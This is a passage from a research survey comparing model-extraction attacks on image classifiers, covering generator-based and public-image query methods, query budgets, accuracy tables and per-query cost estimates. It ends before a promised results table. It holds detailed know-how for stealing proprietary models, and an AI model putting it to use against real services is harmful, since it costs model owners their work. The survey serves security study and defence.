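In the stronger of its two methods, OPT-SYN, the attacker picks random class probabilities, for example 0.5 for airplane, 0.3 for bird and 0.2 for ship. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of a random noise image for 30 steps so that the copy outputs roughly these probabilities, and sends the image to the target. If the target's output differs, the copy can learn from it. The other method, DNN-SYN, trains a generator to make images that the copy confidently assigns to a chosen class.

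Neither method searches for disagreement directly. In the two-pixel example, the copy gives b no weight, so adjusting an image to change the copy's answer would never change b. The attacker would discover the missing weight only because each image starts from noise, in which b already varies. On real images, too, the copy's slopes can't point towards a pattern that has no effect on the copy's output.

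There is only weak evidence that the synthetic images became more like the private training data, as Yuan and colleagues expected them to. People can't recognise anything in the images. For the MNIST classifier, their Fréchet distance to the training data was 258, only slightly below the 275 for the public images, and the public images produced the better copy.

OPT-SYN worked on harder targets, with copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers reaching 84.6% and 80.8%. But it took around 750 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 120 million for the other datasets. Although it avoids gradient queries, it still needs many queries because the target must label a new set of images every round.

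### Disagreement where no real image lies

A generator is rewarded for disagreement on any image it can produce, but the attacker wants the copy to be right on real images. If every real image in the two-pixel example had b = 0, finding the −3 would use queries without improving the copy's accuracy.

This concern is justified because generated images look nothing like the target's data. Truong and colleagues saw no similarity between CIFAR-10 photographs and the images DFME generated late in an attack. In the worst case, such as the separate borders in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, these queries would be useless for the real task.

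The scores above show that correcting the copy's errors on strange images does improve it on photographs, so real networks are not that extreme. But the improvement takes millions of queries, which suggests that many of the corrections have little effect on real images. The papers don't measure what share of the queries is wasted this way.

Searching for disagreement may also help an attacker who wants adversarial examples. Beetham and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 target, using a standard method that builds each example in many small steps. Examples made on a DFME copy fooled the target 83.6% of the time, and those made on a copy from their own attack fooled it 91.0% of the time. The rate was 55.0% for examples made on an ordinary network trained on the same data as the target. The researchers think the millions of queries give the copies slopes more like the target's. However,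 the ordinary network wasn't trained on the target's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that generated queries are better than public images for making adversarial examples.

### Collapse to a few kinds of image

A generator can also settle on a few kinds of image that the copy gets wrong and keep producing variations of them, which is called mode collapse in GANs. The disagreement objective does not prevent this because it does not require images from every class.

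DNN-SYN did about as well as OPT-SYN on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 its copies reached only 33.4% and 12.7%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that collapse explains these results, although they had added a loss term that rewards variety.

More classes make the problem worse. When Beetham and colleagues ran DFME against a CIFAR-100 classifier with 78.0% accuracy, the copy reached 26.5%. They attribute this to DFME having no term for class diversity. Narrow public sets, such as aircraft photographs sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, have the same coverage problem. A generator can in principle correct it during the attack, while an attacker using a narrow public set would have to find other images.

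### Comparing two copies

Two papers from 2023 propose nearly the same repair, which is to train two copies and have the generator look for images on which they disagree with each other. The attacker knows the weights of both copies, so the slopes are exact and training the generator takes no queries at all. Beetham and colleagues justify this with the triangle inequality:

|C₁(x) − C₂(x)| ≤ |C₁(x) − T(x)| + |C₂(x) − T(x)|

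If the two copies' answers are 0.6 apart, at least one of them differs from the target's answer by 0.3 or more, so the image is worth sending to the target.

In the two-pixel example, two copies trained only on images with b = 0 would both learn 2a + 1 but keep their different random starting weights for b. If these weights were 0.4 and −0.2, the copies would disagree by 0.6b, and the generator would learn to raise b. If both weights started at zero, the copies would agree on every image, even where both were wrong. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *DisGUIDE* that two copies could agree completely on wrong answers, though this did not happen in their experiments.

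Beetham and colleagues found that the slopes from two copies were closer than DFME's estimates to those an attacker would get with full access to the target. Their attack reached 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.3% on CIFAR-100.

DisGUIDE adds experience replay and a second term in the generator's loss. This term rewards the generator when the copies' class probabilities, averaged over a batch, are spread evenly over the classes. The attacker can't calculate how the target's answers depend on the generator, so the term relies on the copies' predictions, which are unreliable at first. With DisGUIDE, Rosenthal and colleagues needed 3.1 million queries on average to match the accuracy that DFME reached with 20 million.

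*CaBaGE*, by Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024), extends DisGUIDE in three ways. Eight generators supply equal shares of every batch, so if one collapses, the others still provide variety. The attacker makes 1,000 candidate images for each batch and sends only 250, choosing those on which the copies disagree most and balancing them across classes. The replay is also balanced by class and tends to keep the images that are hardest for the copies.

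The table compares these attacks. The CIFAR-10 targets have about 95.5% accuracy and the CIFAR-100 targets about 78%.

| Attack | Target returns | CIFAR-10 copy | CIFAR-100 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Soft labels | 88.1% (20 million queries) | 26.5% (20 million) |
| Two copies, Beetham and colleagues | Soft labels | 91.3% (20 million) | 45.3% (20 million) |
| DisGUIDE | Soft labels | 94.0% (20 million) | 69.5% (10 million) |
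| CaBaGE | Soft labels | 94.4% (20 million) | 76.0% (10 million) |
| DisGUIDE | Hard labels | 87.9% (8 million) | 58.7% (10 million) |
| CaBaGE | Hard labels | 89.3% (8 million) | 64.5% (10 million) |

With soft labels, CaBaGE came within 2 points of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-100, so generators can now handle a hundred classes when the query budget is large. Hard labels still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than 11 points. In the hard-label tests, CaBaGE also had to discover the number of classes, adding an output to the copies each time the target returned a new class. Some of the gain over DFME may come simply from averaging two copies' predictions on test images, as the attacks with two copies do.

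### The slow start

At the start of an attack, the generator produces images close to noise and the untrained copy disagrees with the target about almost everything, so disagreement is little help in identifying useful images. Thesia and Suthar (2026) call this the "cold start" problem in *DiMEx* and point out that generators waste thousands of queries before they produce meaningful images. This phase may use up the whole of a small query budget.

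*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) examined images that DFME and DisGUIDE generated in attacks with little data. The images had similar noisy patterns, which the paper takes as a sign of collapse, and the copies did little better than random guessing.

CaBaGE does better but doesn't remove the problem. With 250,000 hard-label queries, Rosenthal and colleagues made copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers that reached 33.4% and 26.0% accuracy. With 100,000 queries on SVHN, the copies reached between 76.0% and 84.1%, so an easy target can again make up for poor images. A public query set has no such phase because its first image is already a real picture.

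Part of the improvement at small query budgets comes from reusing old answers more often. DisGUIDE normally trains on three batches of stored images for each new one. With 25,000 queries to one MNIST classifier, DisGUIDE reached 18.1%. When Rosenthal and colleagues raised only the number of stored batches, to twelve as in CaBaGE, DisGUIDE reached 74.1%. CaBaGE reached 86.1% in the same tests. Across 13 targets, CaBaGE was significantly better than DisGUIDE with the extra replay on ten and worse on one. The search for new images therefore helps, but repeated training on a fixed collection of answers can matter more when queries are scarce.

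### Not knowing when to stop

The copy's accuracy can also rise and fall sharply during an attack. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, ran DisGUIDE against a CIFAR-10 classifier with hard labels. The copy had 51.4% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker without test images would not see this difference and could easily stop when the copy's accuracy is low.

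They blame the changing mix of images. Each update to the generator changes the images it produces, and as the copy adapts to the new ones, it forgets some of what it learned from the old ones. Replay reduces this forgetting, but DisGUIDE already used replay in their experiment. A fixed query set can't cause this particular problem because its images don't change during training.

Their own attack, MetaDFME, tries to keep the images more consistent. In each round the attacker makes a temporary version of the generator, adapts it to the current copies in two steps, and uses it to produce the queries. The attacker then moves the original generator part of the way towards the temporary one:

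θ ← θ + r · (θ′ − θ)

where θ and θ′ are the weights of the original and temporary generators and r sets the size of the move. The original generator should therefore retain features that are useful in many rounds, while the temporary one responds to the copies' latest errors.

With 10 million hard-label queries, MetaDFME reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.8% for DisGUIDE in the same tests. DisGUIDE's score is lower here than in its own paper, perhaps partly because Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the target's data to match the range of the generator's images.

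MetaDFME was also steadier for most of the attack. In the second quarter of the budget, its average accuracy was 76.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 points, compared with 61.2% ± 2.0 for DisGUIDE. In the first quarter, though, MetaDFME's interval was wider than DisGUIDE's. These intervals are for an average over many checkpoints, so they understate how much accuracy can vary between checkpoints.

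Oscillation is more severe in some attacks that make their own images than in others. Yuan and colleagues found that OPT-SYN's final copy was on average only 0.79 points less accurate than its best copy during the attack. It is uncertain whether MetaDFME works for the reason given. Nguyen and colleagues say more research is needed on what the shared features are and whether every dataset has them. Adapting the temporary generator in five steps instead of two lowered the copy's accuracy from 85.2% to 83.2%.

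## Comparison at equal query budgets and prices

The MAZE and DFME papers compared generated queries with public images but allowed the generators far more queries. A generator's lead could therefore come from searching for images on which the copy and the target disagree, or simply from getting more answers from the target. The table shows the gap for each target, using the public set that worked best in each paper.

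| Target | Public queries | Copy | Generated queries | Copy | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, Kariyappa and colleagues | 60,000 (MNIST) | 47.3% | 5 million | 81.9% | 83 |
| SVHN, Kariyappa and colleagues | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 92.8% | 5 million | 93.9% | 100 |
| GTSRB, Kariyappa and colleagues | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 89.9% | 30 million | 88.3% | 600 |
| CIFAR-10, Kariyappa and colleagues | 50,000 (CIFAR-100) | 82.6% | 30 million | 89.9% | 600 |
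| SVHN, Truong and colleagues | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 96.0% | 2 million | 95.2% | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, Truong and colleagues | 50,000 (CIFAR-100) | 93.5% | 20 million | 88.1% | 400 |

Even with 40 to 600 times as many queries, the generator produced the less accurate copy in three of the six comparisons, including the one on GTSRB.

Much of MAZE's seven-point lead on CIFAR-10 may come from how Kariyappa and colleagues trained the copy that used public images. Truong and colleagues got 0.98× from the same images, slightly above MAZE's 0.97×. MAZE's copy also trained for longer, processing some 28 million images, counting repeats, over about 14,600 rounds. The public-image copy processed 5 million, in a hundred passes through 50,000 images.

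Longer training can't explain MAZE's large lead on FashionMNIST, because its copy trained on fewer images (about 4.7 million) than the copy made with digits (6 million). The extra queries, the search and the poor choice of digits could all have contributed. Kariyappa and colleagues tried no other public images on this target.

### ImageNet photographs against generators

Zhu and colleagues tested public images and generators in the same experiments, and gave the public images the smaller query budget. Their attack, E³, sends 100,000 ImageNet photographs to the target. To choose them, the attacker turns every class name into a vector with a language model, then adds up each ImageNet class's cosine similarities to all the target's classes. ImageNet classes with higher totals supply more of the queries. The attacker then trains the copy with the high temperature and low-resolution crops described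 earlier.

The main competing generator-based method was IDEAL, published in 2023. It uses the uncertainty of the copy's predictions to train its generator, so it uses no queries to estimate the target's gradients. All the attacks in the table received soft labels, and the column headings give the targets' accuracies.

| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 (95.0%) | CIFAR-10 (95.9%) | CIFAR-100 (77.3%) | CIFAR-100 (81.9%) |
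|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 20 million | 40.6% | 31.2% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| IDEAL | 250,000 (300,000 on CIFAR-100) | 65.2% | 62.3% | 19.1% | 17.1% |
| E³ | 100,000 | 94.4% | 94.0% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| E³ without low-resolution crops | 100,000 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 74.9% | 72.7% |

On the first CIFAR-10 target, E³ beat IDEAL by 29 points with 40% as many queries and about a tenth of the computing time. Marich, which selects public images during the attack, came closest to E³ at the same query budget, reaching 90.7%.

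ImageNet has photographs of dogs, birds, trucks and ships, so many of the queries used to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier are not really unrelated to its task. This overlap makes ImageNet a favourable source, but it probably explains little of the result. E³ scored only 1.22 points higher with its choice of ImageNet images than with CIFAR-100 images, which share no classes with CIFAR-10.

E³ also requires the attacker to know the target's class names, which attacks like *Knockoff Nets* do not. This knowledge helped little, since using random ImageNet images instead lowered the score by only 0.37 points. Better training mattered more, adding about four points when both attacks used 50,000 in-distribution queries (95.5% for E³ and 91.6% for Knockoff Nets). It might also improve the copies in generator-based attacks.

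DFME's score is the weakest part of the comparison, because Truong and colleagues had reported 88.1% with the same 20 million queries. E³ still does well against the best published generator scores. It equalled CaBaGE's 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and, without the crops, CaBaGE's 0.97× on CIFAR-100. On these two tasks, CaBaGE needed 100 to 200 times as many queries to reach about the same accuracy as E³ did with ImageNet photographs.

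### Scores that other researchers could not reproduce

In the DFME paper, Truong and colleagues failed to reproduce MAZE's CIFAR-10 result. Their best copy reached 45.6% accuracy with 20 million queries, about half of the 89.9% that Kariyappa and colleagues had reported with 30 million. Their rerun on SVHN did much better, reaching 91.1% with 2 million queries. They worked from the published description because Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code.

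The DFME code is public, so a lack of code does not explain the low DFME scores that Zhu and colleagues reported. Both reruns were done by researchers presenting a rival attack, who had more reason to tune their own method than the one they were rerunning. The original scores are biased in the opposite direction, because they were obtained after a search for good settings, and the query counts leave out the queries used in that search.

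An attacker without test images is probably closer to the researchers doing the rerun, and every failed attempt uses up queries. Results with public images seem to depend less on the choice of settings. The two CIFAR-10 copies made with CIFAR-100 images differed by less than 0.1×, whereas DFME's results on CIFAR-10 range from 0.32× to 0.92× at the same budget.

### Hard labels and at most 45,000 queries

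In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues fixed the query budget and varied the source of the images. They copied three CIFAR-10 classifiers with hard labels, using images from CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 or Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They prompted Stable Diffusion with class names, as in "cat photo", and asked for about 30 kinds of bird to add variety. They did not search for images on which the copy and the target disagreed. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 copies of a ResNet-34 target that had 93.6% accuracy.

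| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Stable Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

The source of the images made more difference than the number of queries. A thousand original images gave a better copy than 45,000 from Stable Diffusion. CaBaGE needed 8 million hard-label queries to reach 89.3% on CIFAR-10, about the same result as with the 45,000 CINIC-10 images.

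Part of this efficiency comes from pretraining, because the ResNet-18 copies started from ImageNet weights. A smaller copy that started from random weights reached only 24.4% with 1,000 Stable Diffusion images and 67.6% with 45,000. The two networks also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

The CINIC-10 scores may be too favourable. The published version of CINIC-10 combines all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 from ImageNet, so a random sample of 45,000 would include about 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Oliynyk and colleagues do not say whether they removed them, and the scores don't make this clear. In the table, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images alone gave 92.0%, more than 45,000 CINIC-10 images did, so either the researchers removed the overlapping images or the other 35,000 added nothing useful. The CINIC-10 column is best read as an upper limit on what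 related images from another source can achieve.

### Validation scores that mislead the attacker

Oliynyk and colleagues also held back 5,000 images from each source to estimate the copy's quality, as an attacker might. The estimate was too high for the copy trained on 45,000 Stable Diffusion images, which agreed with the target on 92.9% of the held-back images but only 77.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. It was too low for CINIC-10, with 77.9% agreement on the held-back images and 89.6% on the test images. The Stable Diffusion images were easier to classify than real CIFAR-10 photographs, and the CINIC-10 images were harder.

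The estimate can even rise as the copy gets worse, which could mislead an attacker into paying for more queries. Against a target that had started from ImageNet weights, the copy's accuracy on held-back Stable Diffusion pictures rose from 96.9% to 97.6% as the budget grew from 5,000 to 20,000 queries, while its accuracy on real test images fell from 72.0% to 69.0%.

Measuring agreement also uses queries, since the target has to label the held-back images. The budgets in the table exclude these 5,000 queries, five times the smallest budget. In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting such queries.

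### How unrelated photographs compare under hard labels

None of the three sources in these experiments is an unrelated public set. Oliynyk and colleagues include such sets in their list of published attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, which is organized by budget. Three earlier attacks sent 30,000 unrelated images and received hard labels, and their copies reached between 80.5% and 83.1%. Generator-based attacks with hard labels used between 1.6 and 20 million queries, and their copies reached between 29.6% and 87.9%. The best generator-based attack beat the best attack with unrelated images by about five points, but used about 270 times as many queries.

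Below 10,000 queries, Stable Diffusion images seem to work better than unrelated images. With 5,000 queries and a method for selecting among the images, they gave 74.3%. Two attacks with about 8,000 unrelated images gave 31.2% and 71.7%.

Two attacks in the list can be roughly compared at 100,000 queries with soft labels. QUDA, a generator-based attack designed for limited queries, produced a copy with 70.3% accuracy from a target with 81.7%, or 0.86× the target's accuracy. Atli and colleagues' copy, trained on ImageNet photographs, reached 0.93× against a more accurate target. But their copy began with pretrained weights, and the two papers used different networks, so the difference of 0.07× is weak evidence that photographs work better than generated queries.

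### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers give every attack the same query budget. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* allowed each attack 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and as few as 30 on a small subset of ImageNet, always with hard labels. Its own attack used Stable Diffusion images. But budgets this small barely test a generator's search. With its usual settings, DFME uses 256 × (2 + 5) = 1,792 queries per round, so 5,000 queries allow fewer than three updates of the generator.

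DiMEx, the attack by Thesia and Suthar, uses a pretrained generator, Stable Diffusion. It searches the images the generator can produce for ones on which the target is uncertain, then sends the target a cluster of slight variants of each. Although an SVHN classifier is easy to copy, the copy made with 2,000 queries agreed with it on only 52.1% of images. This was still over 16% better than attacks whose generators started from random weights.

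It is unclear how much the search contributed to DiMEx's result, and the realistic pictures may account for most of it. The attack measures uncertainty by the entropy of the target's probabilities, but the experiments assume that the target returns only its top class. The entropy is then zero for every image, so it could not guide the search as described.

In other recent work, Nguyen and colleagues chose not to compare MetaDFME with attacks that use public images. Citing Truong and colleagues, they argued that a sufficiently similar dataset is often unavailable. They also gave DFME 30 million queries on CIFAR-10 and their own attack 10 million, so even comparisons among generator-based attacks don't always use equal query budgets.

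Oliynyk and colleagues argue that comparisons are meaningful only between attackers with the same knowledge, and they put attackers with real images in a different category from those without. This separation makes sense for judging whether a new generator improves on an old one. But anyone can download ImageNet, so a model owner who wants to know which attack is the greater threat has to compare across the categories. The boundary is also less clear than it looks, because Stable Diffusion was trained on real images.

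### Mixing in images of the right kind

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* tests how much unrelated queries add when the attacker already has some of the target's training images. Each attack used 50,000 queries, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. A chosen share came from that set and the rest from SVHN, CIFAR-100 or random noise. The target had 95.5% accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 images | Other images | Copy, soft labels | Copy, hard labels |
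|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49,500 random | 47.2% | 26.4% |
| 500 | 49,500 from SVHN | 75.3% | 68.1% |
| 5,000 | none | 79.2% | not given |
| 5,000 | 45,000 random | 82.6% | 81.3% |

With 500 training images, the choice of the other queries changed the result by 28 points under soft labels. With 5,000 training images, even 45,000 noise images added only about three points. Half of the training set gave 92.1% on its own, and the best addition to it improved the copy by 1.4%.

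Training images can also replace some generated queries. Kariyappa and colleagues found that with 100 training images, MAZE reached the same accuracy as without them using 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

From such results, *Beyond Labeling Oracles* concludes that an attacker needs either in-distribution images or a very large query budget, unless the target's answers to unrelated images reveal how it behaves on its own task. This exception is broad. It evidently includes ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, since E³ reached 94.4% with 100,000 public photographs and no CIFAR-10 training images. The conclusion applies better to targets whose owners have made the answers to unrelated images uninformative.

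### What each query may cost

The same paper asks when copying is cheaper than building a classifier. It puts the cost to either side at

cost = n · (p + c)

where n is the number of images, p the price of a label and c the cost of collecting an image. For CIFAR-10 it treats collection as free and estimates that labelling 60,000 images would cost $2,400 with Amazon's service, or $0.04 each. An attack pays off only if all its queries together cost less than that. For DFME, the limit is

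$2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012 per query

while an attacker who needs only 3,000 in-distribution queries could pay up to $0.80 for each. The table extends the calculation to other attacks. Its last column uses a price of $0.001 per query, which Oliynyk and colleagues give as typical in 2023 for the first million queries. Later millions are cheaper, so the figure for DFME is an upper limit.

| Queries | Number | CIFAR-10 copy | Break-even price per query | Cost at $0.001 per query |
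|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 20 million | 88.1% | $0.00012 | $20,000 |
| IDEAL | 250,000 | 65.2% | $0.0096 | $250 |
| E³ | 100,000 | 94.4% | $0.024 | $100 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 50,000 | 93.5% | $0.048 | $50 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 3,000 | below 79% | $0.80 | $3 |

At this price, querying with either public set costs far less than labelling a new dataset, and DFME probably costs more than labelling one. Yuan and colleagues estimated that their generator-based attack would cost $360,000 on Amazon's service.

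The $0.80 figure is too generous because it assumes that 3,000 images are enough for a copy as good as the target. In the mixing experiments, even 5,000 gave only 79.2%. A copy that starts from pretrained weights needs fewer images, but with 5,000 original images, Oliynyk and colleagues' copy was still more than four points below its target.

CIFAR-10 images are also unusually cheap to label. If a medical image needed a specialist's label that cost $4 instead of $0.04, every break-even price would be a hundred times higher, and DFME would pay off at up to $0.012 per query. The calculation also favours generators by leaving out computing time and the queries an attacker uses to find good settings.

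*Beyond Labeling Oracles* also concludes that, for attackers who have in-distribution images, the target is mainly a labelling service. Copies trained on the target's soft labels, its hard labels and the true labels were almost equally accurate. With 30% of the training images, they also learned at about the same speed. Such an attacker might do just as well buying labels elsewhere.

This argument doesn't apply to unrelated images. A handwritten 7 has no correct label among airplanes, birds and ships, so no labelling service could replace the target's answer. The target also supplies more than a label for such images. In the paper's own experiment with 500 training images and 49,500 random ones, using soft labels instead of hard labels added 21 points.

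Zhu and colleagues accept much of the criticism, agreeing that generators need too many queries and too much computing, and that earlier work exaggerated how cheap copying is. They attribute this to the design of those attacks rather than a limit on copying itself, and offer E³ as proof. For everyday objects, the figures above support them. Their experiments don't cover tasks for which ImageNet has nothing similar, and in-distribution images for those tasks are likely to be scarce and expensive.

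### Separating the search from the number of queries

Many queries are not enough if the images are bad. DFME failed on CIFAR-10 when Truong and colleagues reversed its estimated gradients at random, so gradient-guided search clearly helps a generator that starts from noise.

Searching for disagreement may be unnecessary when the images are good to begin with. Frank and Davis made a CIFAR-10 copy using randomly altered food photographs, without such a search. It was five points more accurate than DFME's and used no more queries to the target. Without the random alterations, their copy made with shader images lost most of its accuracy. Much of the apparent benefit of searching could therefore come from fresh answers to varied images. But their networks and training differed from DFME's, so this is not a controlled comparison.

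A controlled experiment would use one target and give every copy the same architecture, starting weights, type of label and number of training steps. The first copy would learn from public photographs, altered at random before each query so that the supply never runs out. The second would learn from a generator that searches for images on which the copy and the target disagree, and the third from the same generator with its gradients reversed at random. The experiment would test all three at budgets from 50,000 to 20 million queries, including any queries used to choose settings.

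The gap between the two generators at each budget would measure what the search adds to generated images. The rise in the first copy's accuracy would show what additional queries achieve without a search. If the altered photographs matched the searching generator up to 20 million queries, the generator's lead in the older comparisons would be due to the number of queries. The experiment should include a badly matched pair, such as digits and clothing, because a fixed public set left the most errors there for a search to find.

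## Selecting public images and using them to guide a generator

Besides sending a whole public set or training a generator from noise, attackers can pick the most useful images from a large public pool, train a generator to imitate public images, or use a generator that somebody else has already trained on them.

### Learning which categories to query

Orekondy and colleagues worried that random sampling would waste queries, for example by sending too many dog photographs to a bird classifier. In their second version of Knockoff Nets, the attacker learns during the attack which kinds of image to send. Every public image needs a label, such as its ImageNet class, and the labels form a tree from broad to narrow categories. The attacker draws a category at random, sends images from it and calculates a reward from the target's answers.

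Each category has a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities of being drawn. After a draw with reward r, the score of the drawn category changes by

α · (r − r̄) · (1 − π)

where r̄ is the recent average reward, π is the category's probability, and α is one divided by the number of times the attacker has drawn it. In the standard form of this algorithm, the other scores move the opposite way. Suppose dogs, birds and trucks each start with a probability of 1/3. If the first draw of dogs earns 0.8 against an average of 0.5, the score for dogs rises by 0.2 and the other two fall by 0.1. The probability of drawing dogs again rises to 40%.

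The attacker can score each queried image by adding up three rewards. The first, which needs soft labels, is the gap between the target's two highest probabilities. A large gap suggests that the image resembles the training data. The second is higher when the target's answers shift towards classes it has recently returned less often. The third is the loss between the target's answer and the copy's, which is higher for images that the copy gets wrong. MAZE's generator is also trained to produce such images, but here the attacker selects them from a pool.

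Orekondy and colleagues claim better query efficiency for the adaptive version only "in certain settings". Baltz and colleagues still used it in 2026, with the third reward, but they drew their queries from the same datasets as the targets' training data. Their results therefore don't show how well it selects unrelated images.

### Ranking images by the copy's uncertainty

*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack now known as ActiveThief, which ranks individual images instead of categories. The attacker queries the target with random images from the pool and trains a first copy on the answers. This copy then classifies all the remaining images, which requires no queries, and the attacker sends the target those with the most uncertain predictions. After retraining the copy on the new answers, the attacker ranks the pool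 again. A budget of 20,000 queries covers 4,000 validation images, 2,000 initial images and 1,400 images in each of ten rounds.

One measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the copy's probabilities, −Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ. It is highest when every class is equally likely. Suppose the copy gives these probabilities to four candidates:

| Candidate | Airplane | Bird | Ship | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
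| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| D | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.08 |

If limited to two queries, the attacker would send C and D. But the copy treats these images almost identically, so the second answer may add little to the first.

The K-center rule avoids such near-duplicates by picking the image whose probabilities are farthest from those of the nearest image already chosen. If the attacker has already queried an image to which the copy assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the first pick is C. D is close to C, and A is close to the image already queried, so the second pick is B.

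Pal and colleagues also tried choosing images that need only a tiny change to switch the class the copy predicts, both alone and followed by the K-center rule. Their pool was 100,000 ImageNet photographs, the target returned hard labels, and the copy had the target's architecture. The table shows fidelity in per cent for the best of the four rules in each case.

| Target | Random, 10,000 queries | Best rule, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | Best rule, 30,000 | Whole pool, 100,000 |
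|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.6 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 62.4 | 73.5 | 71.6 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 76.8 | 78.4 | 81.6 |
| GTSRB | 67.7 | 72.7 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 91.4 |

Selection helped most on FashionMNIST, where 10,000 chosen images gave a better copy than 30,000 random ones. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference at 10,000 queries, while soft labels raised fidelity from 64.2% to 77.3%. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of selection, because three different rules came first at 10,000 queries and an attacker without test images would not know which to use.

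On FashionMNIST, ImageNet photographs and hard labels gave a copy that agreed with its target on 84.2% of test images. Kariyappa and colleagues' copy of a FashionMNIST classifier, made with MNIST digits and soft labels, was only 47.3% accurate. If the first target was about 91% accurate, like theirs, its copy must have been right on at least 75% of the images. The networks differ, but the gap is so large that Kariyappa and colleagues' copy probably did poorly because the images were digits, not because they came from a fixed public set instead of a generator.

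### Combining criteria and combining copies

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) filters the candidate images in three steps. The attacker first keeps the images for which the copy's predictions are most uncertain, then a varied subset of those, and finally the ones on which the copy's and the target's predictions are likely to differ most. The attacker must estimate this difference from the target's outputs on earlier queries, because the target has not yet classified the candidates.

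They justify the approach with a bound on how far the two models' answers diverge over the queries:

divergence ≤ average loss − entropy of the copy's answers

Training lowers the loss, and choosing uncertain images raises the entropy. However, the bound applies only to the kind of images the attacker sends, so if the queries are digits, it guarantees nothing about images of clothing.

With 1,000 to 8,500 hard-label queries, the copies reached about 60% to 95% of the target's accuracy. This range combines results for image networks, text classifiers and simple logistic regression, so it is of little use for estimating accuracy on any one task. The attacker only needs to know whether the target accepts images, text or tables.

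A single copy's uncertainty can also be a poor guide to its errors. In the two-pixel example, neither entropy nor the K-center rule would favour the image that reveals the missing weight, but copies with different starting weights would give different outputs for it.

In *Army of Thieves* (2024), Jindal, Goyal and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to choose from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They trained five networks of different designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, and calculated the entropy of the five predicted labels for each image. If four networks classify an image as "ship" and one as "truck", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. The entropy is 0 when all five labels match and 1.61 when all five differ.

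With 30,000 hard-label queries, the five networks together reached 82.9% on CIFAR-10, while a single ResNet-34 trained on random images reached 75.6%. Most of this gain seems to come from the networks rather than the selection. The ResNet-34 among the five reached at most 74.2%, slightly less than with random images, while an EfficientNet in the group reached 87.6% alone. The comparison doesn't include the same five networks trained on random images, which would show what the selection added. ActiveThief also scored slightly below random choice in these tests, at 74.2%.

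The EfficientNet was the most accurate network, but the ResNet-34 was more useful for preparing attacks. Adversarial examples made on the ResNet-34 fooled the target, also a ResNet-34, 97.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for those made on the EfficientNet.

Jindal and colleagues also used the images they had not sent. When all five networks gave an image the same class with high confidence, the researchers labelled it with that class and added it to the training data. This required no extra queries, but it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 2.2 points on a classifier of 256 kinds of object. Many of the added images came from a few classes the networks already recognised well, and Jindal and colleagues think this imbalance made the networks forget the rarer classes.

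### The limits of the pool

Selection can only reorder the images already in the pool. If b = 0 in every available image, no ranking will reveal the target's third number. None of Pal and colleagues' selection rules produced a better copy than querying the whole pool did, although on FashionMNIST the best rule came within a point while using 30% of the queries.

Selection therefore mainly saves queries, and it requires little beyond a large, varied pool of images and the computing time to rank them repeatedly. At $0.001 per query, sending 30,000 images instead of 100,000 saves only $70. The saving in queries matters more when the service limits how many can be sent.

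### Training a generator to imitate public images

An attacker can also train a generator on public images and query the target with the new images it produces. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu did this in an attack called DFMS-HL, described in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*. They first trained a GAN on "proxy" images, such as photographs from CIFAR-100 classes that don't occur in CIFAR-10. The GAN's second network, the discriminator, keeps the generated images close to the proxy images.

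The generator also has to produce images from all the target's classes. As in DisGUIDE, its loss has a term that is lower when the copy's predictions on a batch are spread evenly over the classes. Before this training, the target assigned very few of the generator's images to three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Including the term raised the copy's accuracy by about six points.

In DFMS-HL, the attacker trains the generator using only the discriminator and the copy, without searching for disagreement between the copy and the target as MAZE and DFME do. The attack therefore needs only hard labels and uses no queries to estimate the target's slopes. It uses 100,000 queries to prepare two early copies, then 8 million to train the final copy and the generator in alternation. The table shows results against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy.

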